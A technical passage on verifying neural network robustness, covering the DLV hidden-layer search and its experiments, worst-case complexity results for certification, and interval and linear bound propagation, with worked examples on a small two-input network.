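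In the two-input network, the hidden-layer search repeats the input-layer search, because the nine inputs already produce all six points on the hidden grid that an input in the square can produce. Unit steps in the hidden layer do meet the refinement condition on this grid, since they can reproduce every move between the nine inputs. For example, the input step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) corresponds to one hidden step, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the input step from (0, 0) to (1, 1) corresponds to two, from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0).

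### A class change that nine inputs missed

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the deeper search does help. They trained a network on 5,000 points to decide whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs, and is more than 99% accurate.

The input to certify is (3.59, 1.11). The region is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 in the first coordinate and from 0.11 to 2.11 in the second. With a step of 1, DLV tests the input and its eight neighbours on the grid. All nine points have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. But the square also contains inputs of the other class between the tested points. The unit steps are therefore not minimal, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

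DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects neurons 17 and 19. It lets neuron 17 vary by 3.6 in either direction and neuron 19 by 3.52, and it chooses smaller steps to refine those at the input. After mapping the new grid back to the input plane, DLV finds a point with the other class. The network is therefore unsafe at this layer, although the search at the input layer found no problem.

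As the example shows, a deeper search can find a class change that a coarse input grid missed, but it would still miss any change small enough to fit between the new points. For a network this small, a finer input grid was also an option. A step of 0.1 would have given 21 × 21 = 441 points, which a computer can check almost instantly.

### Matching a hidden-layer finding to an input

A region in a hidden layer can contain activations that no input in the original neighbourhood produces, so a class change there does not prove that an adversarial example exists. In the two-input network, for example, h1 and h2 can each reach 2 in the square of radius 1, but not at the same input, as the first section showed. A box around the original activation (0, 0) that covers these values must extend 2 in each direction, so a grid over it with unit steps has 25 points.

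Sixteen of the 25 points have a negative coordinate, which a ReLU cannot output. The table lists six of the remaining nine, and the other three are listed points with h1 and h2 swapped.

| Hidden activation (h1, h2) | Margin | An input that produces it | Can an input in the square produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | Yes |
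| (2, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1) | Yes |
| (2, 1) | −0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | No |
| (2, 2) | −1.5 | (2, 0) | No |

The activation (2, 2) belongs to class B, but the only input that produces it is (2, 0), which is twice as far from the origin as the neighbourhood allows. A verifier that didn't check whether an input in the neighbourhood could produce the activation would report an adversarial example for a robust input. The next methods, which carry bounds through the layers instead of points, must also handle this impossible combination of values.

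Let Pre₀(a) be the set of inputs that produce the hidden activation a. If a leads to a different class, it refutes N, η₀ ⊨ x only if Pre₀(a) and η₀ share an input. When the search starts in a hidden layer and the user has specified no input region, Huang and colleagues use a weaker test, which accepts any input that produces the activation and gets a different class. Such an input is misclassified if a person would still give it the original label, but it need not lie within any particular distance of the original image.

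To find the class of a changed activation, DLV constructs an input that produces it and runs the network on that input. It constructs the input by working backwards one layer at a time. For piecewise linear layers, it uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. If Z3 finds no solution, DLV discards the changed activation. For sigmoid layers, it applies the inverse of the activation function. For max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block of neurons, it replaces that value and reuses the other values from the original image.

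Several inputs may produce the same activation, and DLV needs only one of them because they all get the same class. This holds only if the inputs agree on the entire layer, since two images that agree on only some of its neurons can still get different classes.

### How DLV chooses regions and steps

In the first layer it searches, DLV selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the average activation. Huang and colleagues reason that these neurons carry the most explicit information about the image, so changing them is more likely to change the class. Selecting neurons by their derivatives was less effective in their experiments.

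In each later layer, DLV takes every neuron it selected in the previous layer, considers the neurons that receive input from that neuron, and picks the one furthest from the layer's average. The number of selected neurons therefore can't grow from one layer to the next.

Z3 then checks the two relations between layers. To find the new region, DLV starts with a small one and enlarges it until Z3 confirms that mapping it back covers the earlier region. The condition on the manipulations is harder to check because it contains alternating quantifiers. For every activation in the earlier region and every step from it, there must be a sequence of steps in the new layer that ends in the right place.

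Solving this condition exactly tends to produce steps so small that the grid has too many points to search. DLV therefore accepts an approximate match, in which the sequence of new steps need not end exactly at the target as long as the target lies in the box of the last step and that step is no longer than a chosen precision ε. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for the network with two inputs and to 1.0 for all the image networks.

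The exact version of Theorem 3 doesn't cover this approximation. If the new steps pass near an earlier test point without landing on it, finding no misclassification in the new layer no longer implies that the earlier point has the original class.

DLV gives Z3 one layer at a time and runs the network itself to compute the class of each test point. This lets DLV process far larger networks than the earlier method Huang and colleagues contrast it with, which encoded an entire network as constraints and could handle only six neurons.

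### Splitting a layer into features

Even a small selection of neurons has too many combinations of values to search in full. If 150 neurons can each take three values, there are 3^150, or about 3.7 × 10^71, combinations. DLV therefore divides the selected neurons into features, as DeepGame later did with pixels, and varies one feature at a time while holding the others fixed. A feature of five neurons has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so dividing the 150 neurons into 30 features leaves only 30 × 243 = 7,290 combinations to check.

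This reduction relies on the assumption that the features are independent, so their order doesn't matter and searching each group separately is enough. Huang and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with images, where the shapes of a dog's eyes and ears are distinct features. They expect features to become more explicit and independent in deeper layers. They don't prove that the groups are independent, and DLV selects them by a simple rule based on distance from the average.

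Searching features separately can miss a class change that occurs only when they change together. In the two-input network, suppose that h1 and h2 form separate features and that each can rise from 0 to 2. If only one rises to 2 and the other stays at 0, the margin is 0.5, so each feature looks safe by itself. If both rise to 2, the margin falls to −1.5. The input (2, 0) produces this activation, so the hidden region contains a real class change. This is not unusual, because every neuron's argument is a weighted sum in which several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one.

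DLV also tests some combined changes by checking a sequence of points that runs through the features. Single-path search follows one order, starting with the most prominent features. Multi-path search considers different orders and can find adversarial examples closer to the original. Thirty features have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders, so in practice DLV samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepGame later used for its upper bounds.

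### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For all four image networks, they used a step of 1.0, one step in each direction and features of five neurons. The number of test points in the table is calculated from these settings and applies to the first layer searched, with a separate search for each feature.

| Data | First layer searched | Neurons selected, at most | Test points | Time to find an adversarial example |
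|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 150 | 7,290 | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 500 | 24,300 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1 | 1,000 | 48,600 | Seconds to about 20 minutes in two examples |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 2 | 20,000 | 972,000 | – |

The MNIST network has 600,810 parameters and is more than 99% accurate. Its first layer has 21,632 neurons, of which DLV searched at most 0.7%. For most images, DLV found a class change after altering fewer than 100 neurons, and for some after fewer than 30. When Huang and colleagues limited it to 40 altered neurons, it reached the output layer for some images and declared them safe at every layer. Those verdicts may therefore be due more to the 40-neuron limit than to the network's robustness.

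The result also depended on the limit for a CIFAR-10 image. As the limit rose in stages from 25 neurons to 145, DLV reported the image safe at every stage but the last, when it found an altered version that the network classified as a truck. The alterations were large enough for people to notice.

The traffic-sign network distinguishes 43 kinds of sign. It recognised a stop sign with full confidence, but DLV took about 20 minutes to find an altered version that the network classified as a 30 mph speed limit with 79% confidence. An 80 mph sign took only seconds, and the network classified the altered version as 30 mph with 99% confidence. Huang and colleagues give the L1 and L2 distances for the stop sign as 0.045 and 0.19. These figures must already be scaled for image size, because the unscaled L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm.

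VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, has 138 million parameters and 3,211,264 neurons in the layer that DLV searched. For one photograph of a street sign, DLV altered 6,346 of these neurons, or 0.2%, and the network then classified the sign as a bird house. For another, DLV declared the image safe after altering 20,000 neurons, less than 1% of the layer, without changing the class.

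Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attack programs on 500 randomly selected MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) changes only a small set of pixels, which it chooses using partial derivatives. DLV searched the first hidden layer along a single path.

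| Method | Most permissive setting | Adversarial examples found | Rank by average distance (1 = closest) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Each pixel moves by 0.4 | 97.2% | 3 | Shortest |
| DLV | Up to 450 neurons | 98% | 2 | 1–2 minutes |
| JSMA | Change of 0.4 per pixel | 99% | 1 | About 10 minutes for 10 classes |

JSMA took ten minutes to cover ten target classes, so Huang and colleagues consider its running time similar to DLV's. In a separate test, DLV searched the input layer along many paths and found an adversarial example at a scaled L2 distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA, but the test used a single image, which is too few to rank the two methods.

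These comparisons measure how well DLV attacks a network, not its ability to certify robustness. In the 500-image test, DLV reported failure on the 2% of images where it reached its limit without finding a class change. Those failures do not certify the images. The experiments give no certified accuracy at a fixed input radius for any of the networks.

Faster attack programs than DLV soon appeared. Huang's *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* later compared DLV with DeepGame. On MNIST, DLV changed an average of 13 pixels per image and took 181 seconds, while DeepGame changed 6 pixels and took 4 seconds. On CIFAR-10, DLV took 158 seconds and DeepGame took 5, and DeepGame again changed fewer pixels.

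### What a "safe" verdict depends on

Huang and colleagues state that DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists for the given region and manipulations. This guarantee extends to the continuous region only if the manipulations are minimal, and the practical version of DLV makes further approximations.

| Choice | MNIST setting | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | At most 150 of 21,632 | Changes that involve the other neurons |
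| Step size | 1.0 | Class changes between neighbouring grid points |
| Precision | 1.0 | Test points that the next layer's steps reproduce only approximately |
| Feature independence | Groups of five | Harmful combinations of changes in different groups |
| Starting layer | First hidden layer | Nearby images whose activations are not on the hidden grid |

The choice of neurons severely limits what DLV can certify at the input. The number 21,632 equals 32 × 26 × 26, the number of neurons that 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels would produce from a 28 × 28 image. With such filters, each pixel away from the border feeds 9 × 32 = 288 neurons. Changing one pixel could then alter more neurons than DLV varies in its whole search, so a "safe" verdict wouldn't cover every one-pixel change.

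The main defence of the step size is that digital images are discrete, so there is nothing to check between two neighbouring pixel levels. This is correct at the input layer, where a step of one level is minimal because it can't skip over an image. A full search in such steps would prove robustness for every digital image in the region. But even a region with a small radius contains far too many images to check, and Huang and colleagues describe a search in unit steps as exhaustive but impractical.

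The defence doesn't justify the step sizes used in the experiments. Digital images produce only finitely many hidden activations, but these are not evenly spaced at intervals of 1.0, so the activations of many real images can lie between two neighbouring points on DLV's hidden grid. The search could use finer steps, but it would then have more points to check. With five values per neuron instead of three, a group of five neurons has 3,125 combinations instead of 243.

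An adversarial example found by DLV is easy to confirm, but a "safe" verdict applies only to the points that DLV tested, unless we can show separately that the class can't change between them. The nine-point search at (3.59, 1.11) returned "safe" for a square that contained inputs of the other class, so a verifier that treated this verdict as a certificate would be unsound.

Removing the approximations makes the search too large to be practical. Each additional group of five neurons adds 243 points to the search if the features are assumed to be independent, but multiplies the number of points by 243 if they are not. Huang and colleagues conclude that verification is "exponential in the number of features and has prohibitive complexity for larger images". They suggest running the search in parallel, but a thousand processors would not be enough to offset the growth from two additional groups.

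## How hard is certification in the worst case?

The exhaustive searches described so far all become impractical as the number of pixels or neurons they vary grows. Even a cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid this for every ReLU network. According to complexity theory, which studies how running times must grow with problem size, no algorithm can determine robustness quickly for every such network if P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists believe it.

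### Adversarial examples are easier to check than proofs

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. For certification, the question consists of the network's weights, the input and the radius, all written as fractions. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one.

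Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, because the example itself is a short proof that one run of the network can check. Deciding whether the network is robust at the input is the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is in coNP, and nothing guarantees a short proof that a network is robust.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* and claimed that the problem is NP-complete. Their argument had a gap because it ignored the length of the numbers in an adversarial example, which are real and could take infinitely many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022) closed the gap in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* with a different proof, which records only whether each ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off.

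Fixing this on/off pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, makes the whole network linear. Searching for an adversarial example with that pattern then means solving a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities. A computer can find a solution, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. If there is a solution, there is one whose coordinates are fractions of reasonable length.

For the two-input network from the first section, the pattern with both ReLUs on gives the conditions

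x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, 2.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0, and −r ≤ x1, x2 ≤ r.

At r = 1.25 the constraints have the solution (1.25, 0), which is the adversarial example. At r = 1 they have no solution, but this rules out adversarial examples for only one on/off pattern. Proving robustness this way requires solving four linear programs, one for each pattern. With 30 unstable neurons, there would be about a billion. As Sälzer and Lange note, the problem is in P if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

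### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it.

Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example, in which ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

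(X0 ∨ X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (¬X0 ∨ X1 ∨ ¬X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3).

Suppose for now that each network input must be exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). Three small building blocks, called gadgets, are then enough to compute the formula:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

and(a, b, c) = a + b + c

The "or" gadget returns 0 when its three inputs are all 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU's argument is zero or negative and the gadget returns 1. The "and" gadget adds up the clauses' values, so the network's output for the example is

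y = or(x0, x1, x2) + or(1 − x0, x1, 1 − x2) + or(1 − x1, x2, x3).

This equals 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies all three clauses. The network has one "or" gadget per clause, so its size grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

The translation fails because a real network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If all inputs are ½, each "or" gadget receives a total of 1.5 and returns 1, so every clause counts as satisfied even when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

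Katz and colleagues added a gadget to each input to exclude such values. For a small constant ε, it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1).

They claimed that the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and x = ½, for example, both ReLUs return 0, so the gadget accepts a value it was supposed to exclude. It accepts every input between 0 and 1.

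Their replacement is

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and ½, so bool(x) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring bool(x) to be zero for every input fixes the flawed translation in the original proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard, as originally claimed.

### The formula as a certification problem

These conditions on the outputs are more general than robustness requires. But Sälzer and Lange also give a version with one hidden layer and one output, which needs only a small change to become an ordinary certification problem.

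Let the given input be (½, ½, ½, ½) and the neighbourhood the L∞ ball of radius ½, so that every coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. Class B's score is

|x0 − ½| + |x1 − ½| + |x2 − ½| + |x3 − ½| − ReLU(1 − x0 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the hidden layer has 11 neurons. The first four terms increase as the inputs move towards 0 or 1, and each of the last three subtracts 1 at corners where its clause fails. Class A has a constant score of 1.5.

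| Input (x0, x1, x2, x3) | Clause that fails | Score of B | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | – | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | First | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Second | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | Third | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | None | 2 | −0.5 |

The last row is an adversarial example, and it gives a satisfying assignment: X1 and X2 are true, X0 and X3 false.

For a formula with n variables, A's score is n/2 − ½. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, B's score can reach n/2, which makes the margin −½. If it has none, and each clause uses three different variables, the margin is at least ½ everywhere in the neighbourhood. This is because rounding any input to the nearest corner gives an assignment that fails some clause. If the rounding moves the coordinates by a total of E, the input's reward is n/2 − E and its penalty for that clause is at least 1 − E, so B's score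 is at most n/2 − 1.

A verifier that could always certify or refute robustness in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Because of the gap between −½ and ½, the difficulty doesn't depend on ties or extreme numerical precision. Even an estimate of the smallest margin with an error below ½ would determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Simpler networks and low precision

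Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard under two other simplifications of the network. In the first, each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, but the network also has neurons without an activation function. In the second, all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, which are zero, any chosen positive number and any chosen negative number. Both results are for a somewhat more general problem than robustness, in which conditions can apply to several outputs at once.

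Quantised networks store their weights, and often the values they compute, as low-precision numbers to save memory. The hardness result for three weight values covers networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem easier, because the first version of the 3-SAT translation then works without gadgets. If the network's integers are large enough to count the clauses, finding an input that reaches a target score is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because such an input is a short string of bits that we can check by running the network.

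### Approximate answers

A verifier could still be useful if it guaranteed a radius reasonably close to the maximum safe radius. However, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n of the maximum safe radius for the L1 norm. Here n is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

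The theorem describes behaviour as n grows, so it sets no firm limit for a network of a particular size. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. If the formula applied exactly at that size, no fast method could be guaranteed to certify even a ninth of the true radius on every network. The theorem also doesn't rule out a method that does much better on most networks.

A second result from Weng and colleagues assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. This hypothesis holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. If the hypothesis is true, coming within the same factor takes more than 2^o(n^c) steps for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

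Even approximating a network's highest score over a box within any constant factor is NP-hard, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. This is because a maximum of zero and a tiny positive maximum differ by an infinite factor, so any such approximation would reveal whether the network can produce a positive score.

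### Lipschitz constants

The first two sections used Lipschitz constants to turn test points into certificates. A loose constant made those certificates much weaker, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Virmaux and Scaman proved this in 2018 for the L2 norm and networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extended it to the other L_p norms, including L1 and L∞.

For networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. The proof takes a network f with one hidden layer and passes its output through one more ReLU. The new network's constant is zero if f is never positive, because the output is then always zero, and positive otherwise. An approximation within any fixed factor would therefore reveal whether f can be positive, which is NP-hard to decide.

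Input-convex networks are a partial exception. Their weights after the first layer are never negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues compute the L1 constant of these networks in polynomial time and the L∞ constant in time proportional to 2^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. The score h1 + h2 in the two-input network is input-convex. Its gradients in the four activation regions are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). The largest sum of absolute entries is 2, the L∞ constant found in the first section. Under the L2 norm, computing the exact constant remains NP-hard even for input-convex networks with one hidden layer.

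### Networks with few inputs

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input per variable, so it doesn't show that networks with few inputs are hard to certify. A verifier can handle these networks by listing all the activation regions and solving a linear program in each.

Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the list one layer at a time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs), and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. Within each region, the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer divide it along hyperplanes again. If h is the number of hidden layers and n the number of neurons in each, the total running time is

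n^(h·d) · poly(N),

where poly(N) is a polynomial in the length N of the network's description.

In the two-input network, the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 create four regions. With five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, as in the smaller collision-avoidance network that Jia and Rinard tested, the first layer can create up to 2,369,936 regions. Five such layers give an upper bound of about 7.5 × 10^31 regions, although a trained network may have far fewer.

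For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this running time is polynomial, but d appears in the exponent. An algorithm that took 2^d · N² steps would be much faster. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, it would take about a billion steps, compared with 10^30 for N^d. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind, in which d affects the running time but not the power of N.

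Certification is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even for networks with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with h hidden layers can produce a positive output is W[h]-hard with respect to that number. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain increasingly general problems, and experts believe that the hardest problems in each class are not fixed-parameter tractable. The result matters because researchers often assume that real data, such as images, vary in only a few meaningful ways.

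The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether we can choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has just k inputs, one for each colour. Each node has a code number, and setting the input for its colour to that number selects the node.

The hidden layer uses three ReLUs to create each narrow spike, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. One set of spikes adds a point for each input that matches a node's code. Another adds a point for each pair of inputs whose sum matches the sum of the codes of two nodes joined by an edge. Different pairs of nodes must therefore have different sums. If the red nodes had codes 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could come from either 1 + 4 or 2 + 3. Blue codes of 4 and 8 avoid this, because the four sums of a red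 and a blue code are then 5, 6, 9 and 10.

Suppose the only edge joins red node 1 and blue node 8. The input (1, 8) then scores three points, two for the nodes and one for the edge, while (2, 4) scores two. In general, the highest score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable set of nodes exists, and at least one point lower otherwise.

Under the exponential time hypothesis, the running time for finding such a set has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. The network has d = k inputs, so the exponent for certification must grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the exponent by a constant factor, for example from d to d/2. They also show that, under the same hypothesis, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows only in proportion to the sum of depth and dimension.

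### One input and many layers

A network with one input and one hidden layer is easy to certify. Its n neurons divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, and checking the ends of each is enough. Froese and colleagues also proved that with unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard even for one input.

The construction stores many choices in the digits of one number. For example, the input 472 could represent choosing items 4, 7 and 2 from ten. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input reaches, which gives 4, and the network subtracts 400. The next layer extracts the 7 from 72 in the same way, and a third recovers the 2. The remaining layers check whether the three choices satisfy a logical formula. More choices require more layers, but the network still needs only one input.

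In the preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) limit the number of neurons per layer as well. They prove that certification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in every layer, over four-dimensional boxes of inputs. A deep network can therefore be hard to certify even if every layer is narrow.

They also study networks that run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, as can happen when a neural network controls a machine. Such a network can simulate any computer program. Two of its four inputs store the program's memory as strings of base-4 digits, with 1 for a zero bit and 3 for a one bit. The first holds the part of the memory to the left of the program's current position, and the second holds the program's state and the rest of the memory. Numbers that start with 1 are at most 0.5 and numbers that start with 3 are at least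 0.75, and this gap lets a continuous function read the first bit. Many points in the input box contain other digits, so another of the four values permanently records when the simulation reads an invalid digit.

The difficulty of predicting whether the network ever reaches a forbidden region depends on how the question specifies the maximum number of steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Exact class | Consequence |
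|---|---|---|
| Written in unary, as one mark per step | NP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm, without any unproved assumption |
| None | RE-complete | No algorithm can always answer |

The first two rows differ because writing down a step count of about a million takes 20 digits in binary but about a million marks in unary. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a proof may take exponential time. The last two rows do not apply to certifying a single image, which requires only one run of a network with a fixed number of layers.

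### Other norms and activation functions

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that certification is in coNP for the L1 and L∞ norms whenever the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. As before, the short proof of a failure records which piece each neuron uses. If the neurons have no activation function, the network is linear and certification is in P.

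This proof doesn't cover the L2 norm, because linear inequalities can't describe the curved boundary of an L2 ball. For ReLU networks, however, it can be adapted with a small change. Finding the adversarial example closest to the input within one activation region means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints, which can also be done in polynomial time. The L2 problem is therefore also in coNP. It is no easier than the L1 and L∞ problems, because Wurm shows how to translate those into L2 problems by adding layers that map the L2 ball onto the smaller or differently shaped region.

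Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh cause a different problem. Their outputs are usually irrational, so a computer may be unable to determine exactly which of two scores is larger. Wurm notes that exact certification with functions like the exponential could be as hard as a long-standing problem in logic that is not known to be decidable.

Bournez and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance δ. The verifier must return "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. In this form, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even with only six neurons per layer.

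### Counting the unsafe inputs

Sometimes it is useful to know what share of a neighbourhood is unsafe. If the inputs are discrete, this is a counting problem. The relevant class is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains the problems of counting the valid proofs for a question in NP. Counting the proofs is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and can be much harder.

In the 3-SAT example, six of the 16 corners fail a clause and the other ten are adversarial. In general, the number of adversarial corners equals the number of satisfying assignments, and counting these is #P-complete. A fast way to count adversarial corners would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in #P.

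Counting can be hard even where certification is easy. This happens in additive models, which process each input feature with its own small network and add up the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study these models when some features stay fixed and the others vary freely. If each feature has only a few possible values, we can certify the prediction in polynomial time by finding the worst value of each free feature separately and adding up their effects. But counting how many combinations of the free features' values preserve the prediction is #P-complete.

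Counting becomes manageable when the model's coefficients are small whole numbers, because the program can count the combinations that lead to each running total. But even certification becomes coNP-hard when the features are continuous. Bassan and colleagues allow the small networks to have any depth, so finding the worst value of even one feature can be hard, as in the single-input networks above.

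### What this means for trained networks

The hardness results concern the worst case over all networks, and their proofs use networks built to encode hard problems. The results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to certify. If a network has 10,000 ReLUs but only ten are unstable in the neighbourhood, 1,024 linear programs are enough for a complete proof. If the margin is large, one evaluation and a loose Lipschitz constant may be enough.

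The results also don't show that trained networks are easy to certify. Froese and colleagues point out that their networks with one hidden layer use small weights and only a few nonzero weights per neuron, so neither property guarantees fast certification. Certification would be fast if the activation regions were few and easy to list, but Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would ensure this or whether trained networks satisfy them.

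The results imply that, unless P = NP, a sound general-purpose verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must leave some robust inputs uncertified, and a complete one must sometimes take longer than polynomial time. A sound verifier that certified every robust input in polynomial time would fail to certify an input only when an adversarial example existed. It would therefore determine in polynomial time whether an adversarial example exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

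## What can be certified by passing bounds through the layers once?

The methods in this section start with the whole neighbourhood around the input and compute, one layer at a time, a set that contains every value the layer can take. They run quickly but leave some robust inputs uncertified.

### Why a set that is too large still gives a proof

A verifier first finds a set that contains the first layer's values for every input in the neighbourhood. From that set it computes another that contains everything the next layer can produce, and so on to the output. The last set contains the scores of every input in the neighbourhood, so if the margin is positive throughout this set, the network is robust.

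The sets usually contain some values that no input in the neighbourhood produces. These extra values can only lower the smallest margin the verifier calculates, so they can't lead to a false certificate, but they can prevent the verifier from certifying a network that is robust at the input. In the two-input network with r = 1, for example, a set that contains the impossible point h1 = h2 = 2 gives a margin of −1.5, so the verifier can't issue a certificate.

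A negative result doesn't prove that the network isn't robust at the input, since it may come from a combination of values that can't occur. The methods below differ mainly in how many of these combinations they rule out.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method keeps a range for each neuron. If each input xⱼ of a layer lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the weighted sum z = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ lies between

lower = b + Σ (wⱼ·lⱼ over positive weights) + Σ (wⱼ·uⱼ over negative weights)

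upper = b + Σ (wⱼ·uⱼ over positive weights) + Σ (wⱼ·lⱼ over negative weights).

A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice. At the output, for each competing class, the verifier should bound the difference between that class's score and the predicted class's score as a single weighted sum, because the effects of a hidden neuron that raises both scores then partly cancel.

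In the two-input network, x1 and x2 range from −r to r, so z1 and z2 range from −2r to 2r, and h1 and h2 from 0 to 2r. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 4r. This bound is −1.5 at r = 1 and positive only for r below 0.625, so the method certifies only radii less than half the maximum safe radius of 1.25.

The loss occurs because separate ranges for h1 and h2 don't show how the two are related. As *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, interval propagation assumes that all the worst cases in earlier layers can happen at once.

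### Linear bounds

We can keep some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known algorithms that do this.

A stable ReLU is already linear. For an unstable one, whose argument z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the straight line between the two ends of the graph lies on or above the ReLU:

h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it:

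h ≥ α·z.

To bound the margin from below, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each hidden neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each line's argument as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, collects terms and repeats until only the network's inputs are left.

In the two-input network, l = −2r and u = 2r, so each upper line is h ≤ z/2 + r. Both neurons have negative coefficients in the margin, which gives

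margin ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + r) − (z2/2 + r).

Since z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, this simplifies to

margin ≥ 2.5 − 2r − x1.

The lowest value in the square is 2.5 − 3r. It is −0.5 at r = 1 and reaches zero at about r = 0.833, which is the largest certified radius.

The improvement comes from cancelling x2 before choosing the worst input. If we had instead inserted the largest values of z1 and z2 separately, the result would have been 2.5 − 4r again. In general, the procedure ends with a linear function a·x′ + c that never exceeds the margin. Over an L∞ ball of radius r around x, its smallest value is

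a·x + c − r·(|a1| + … + |an|).

For an L2 ball, the length of a replaces the sum in brackets, and for an L1 ball, the largest |aᵢ| does.

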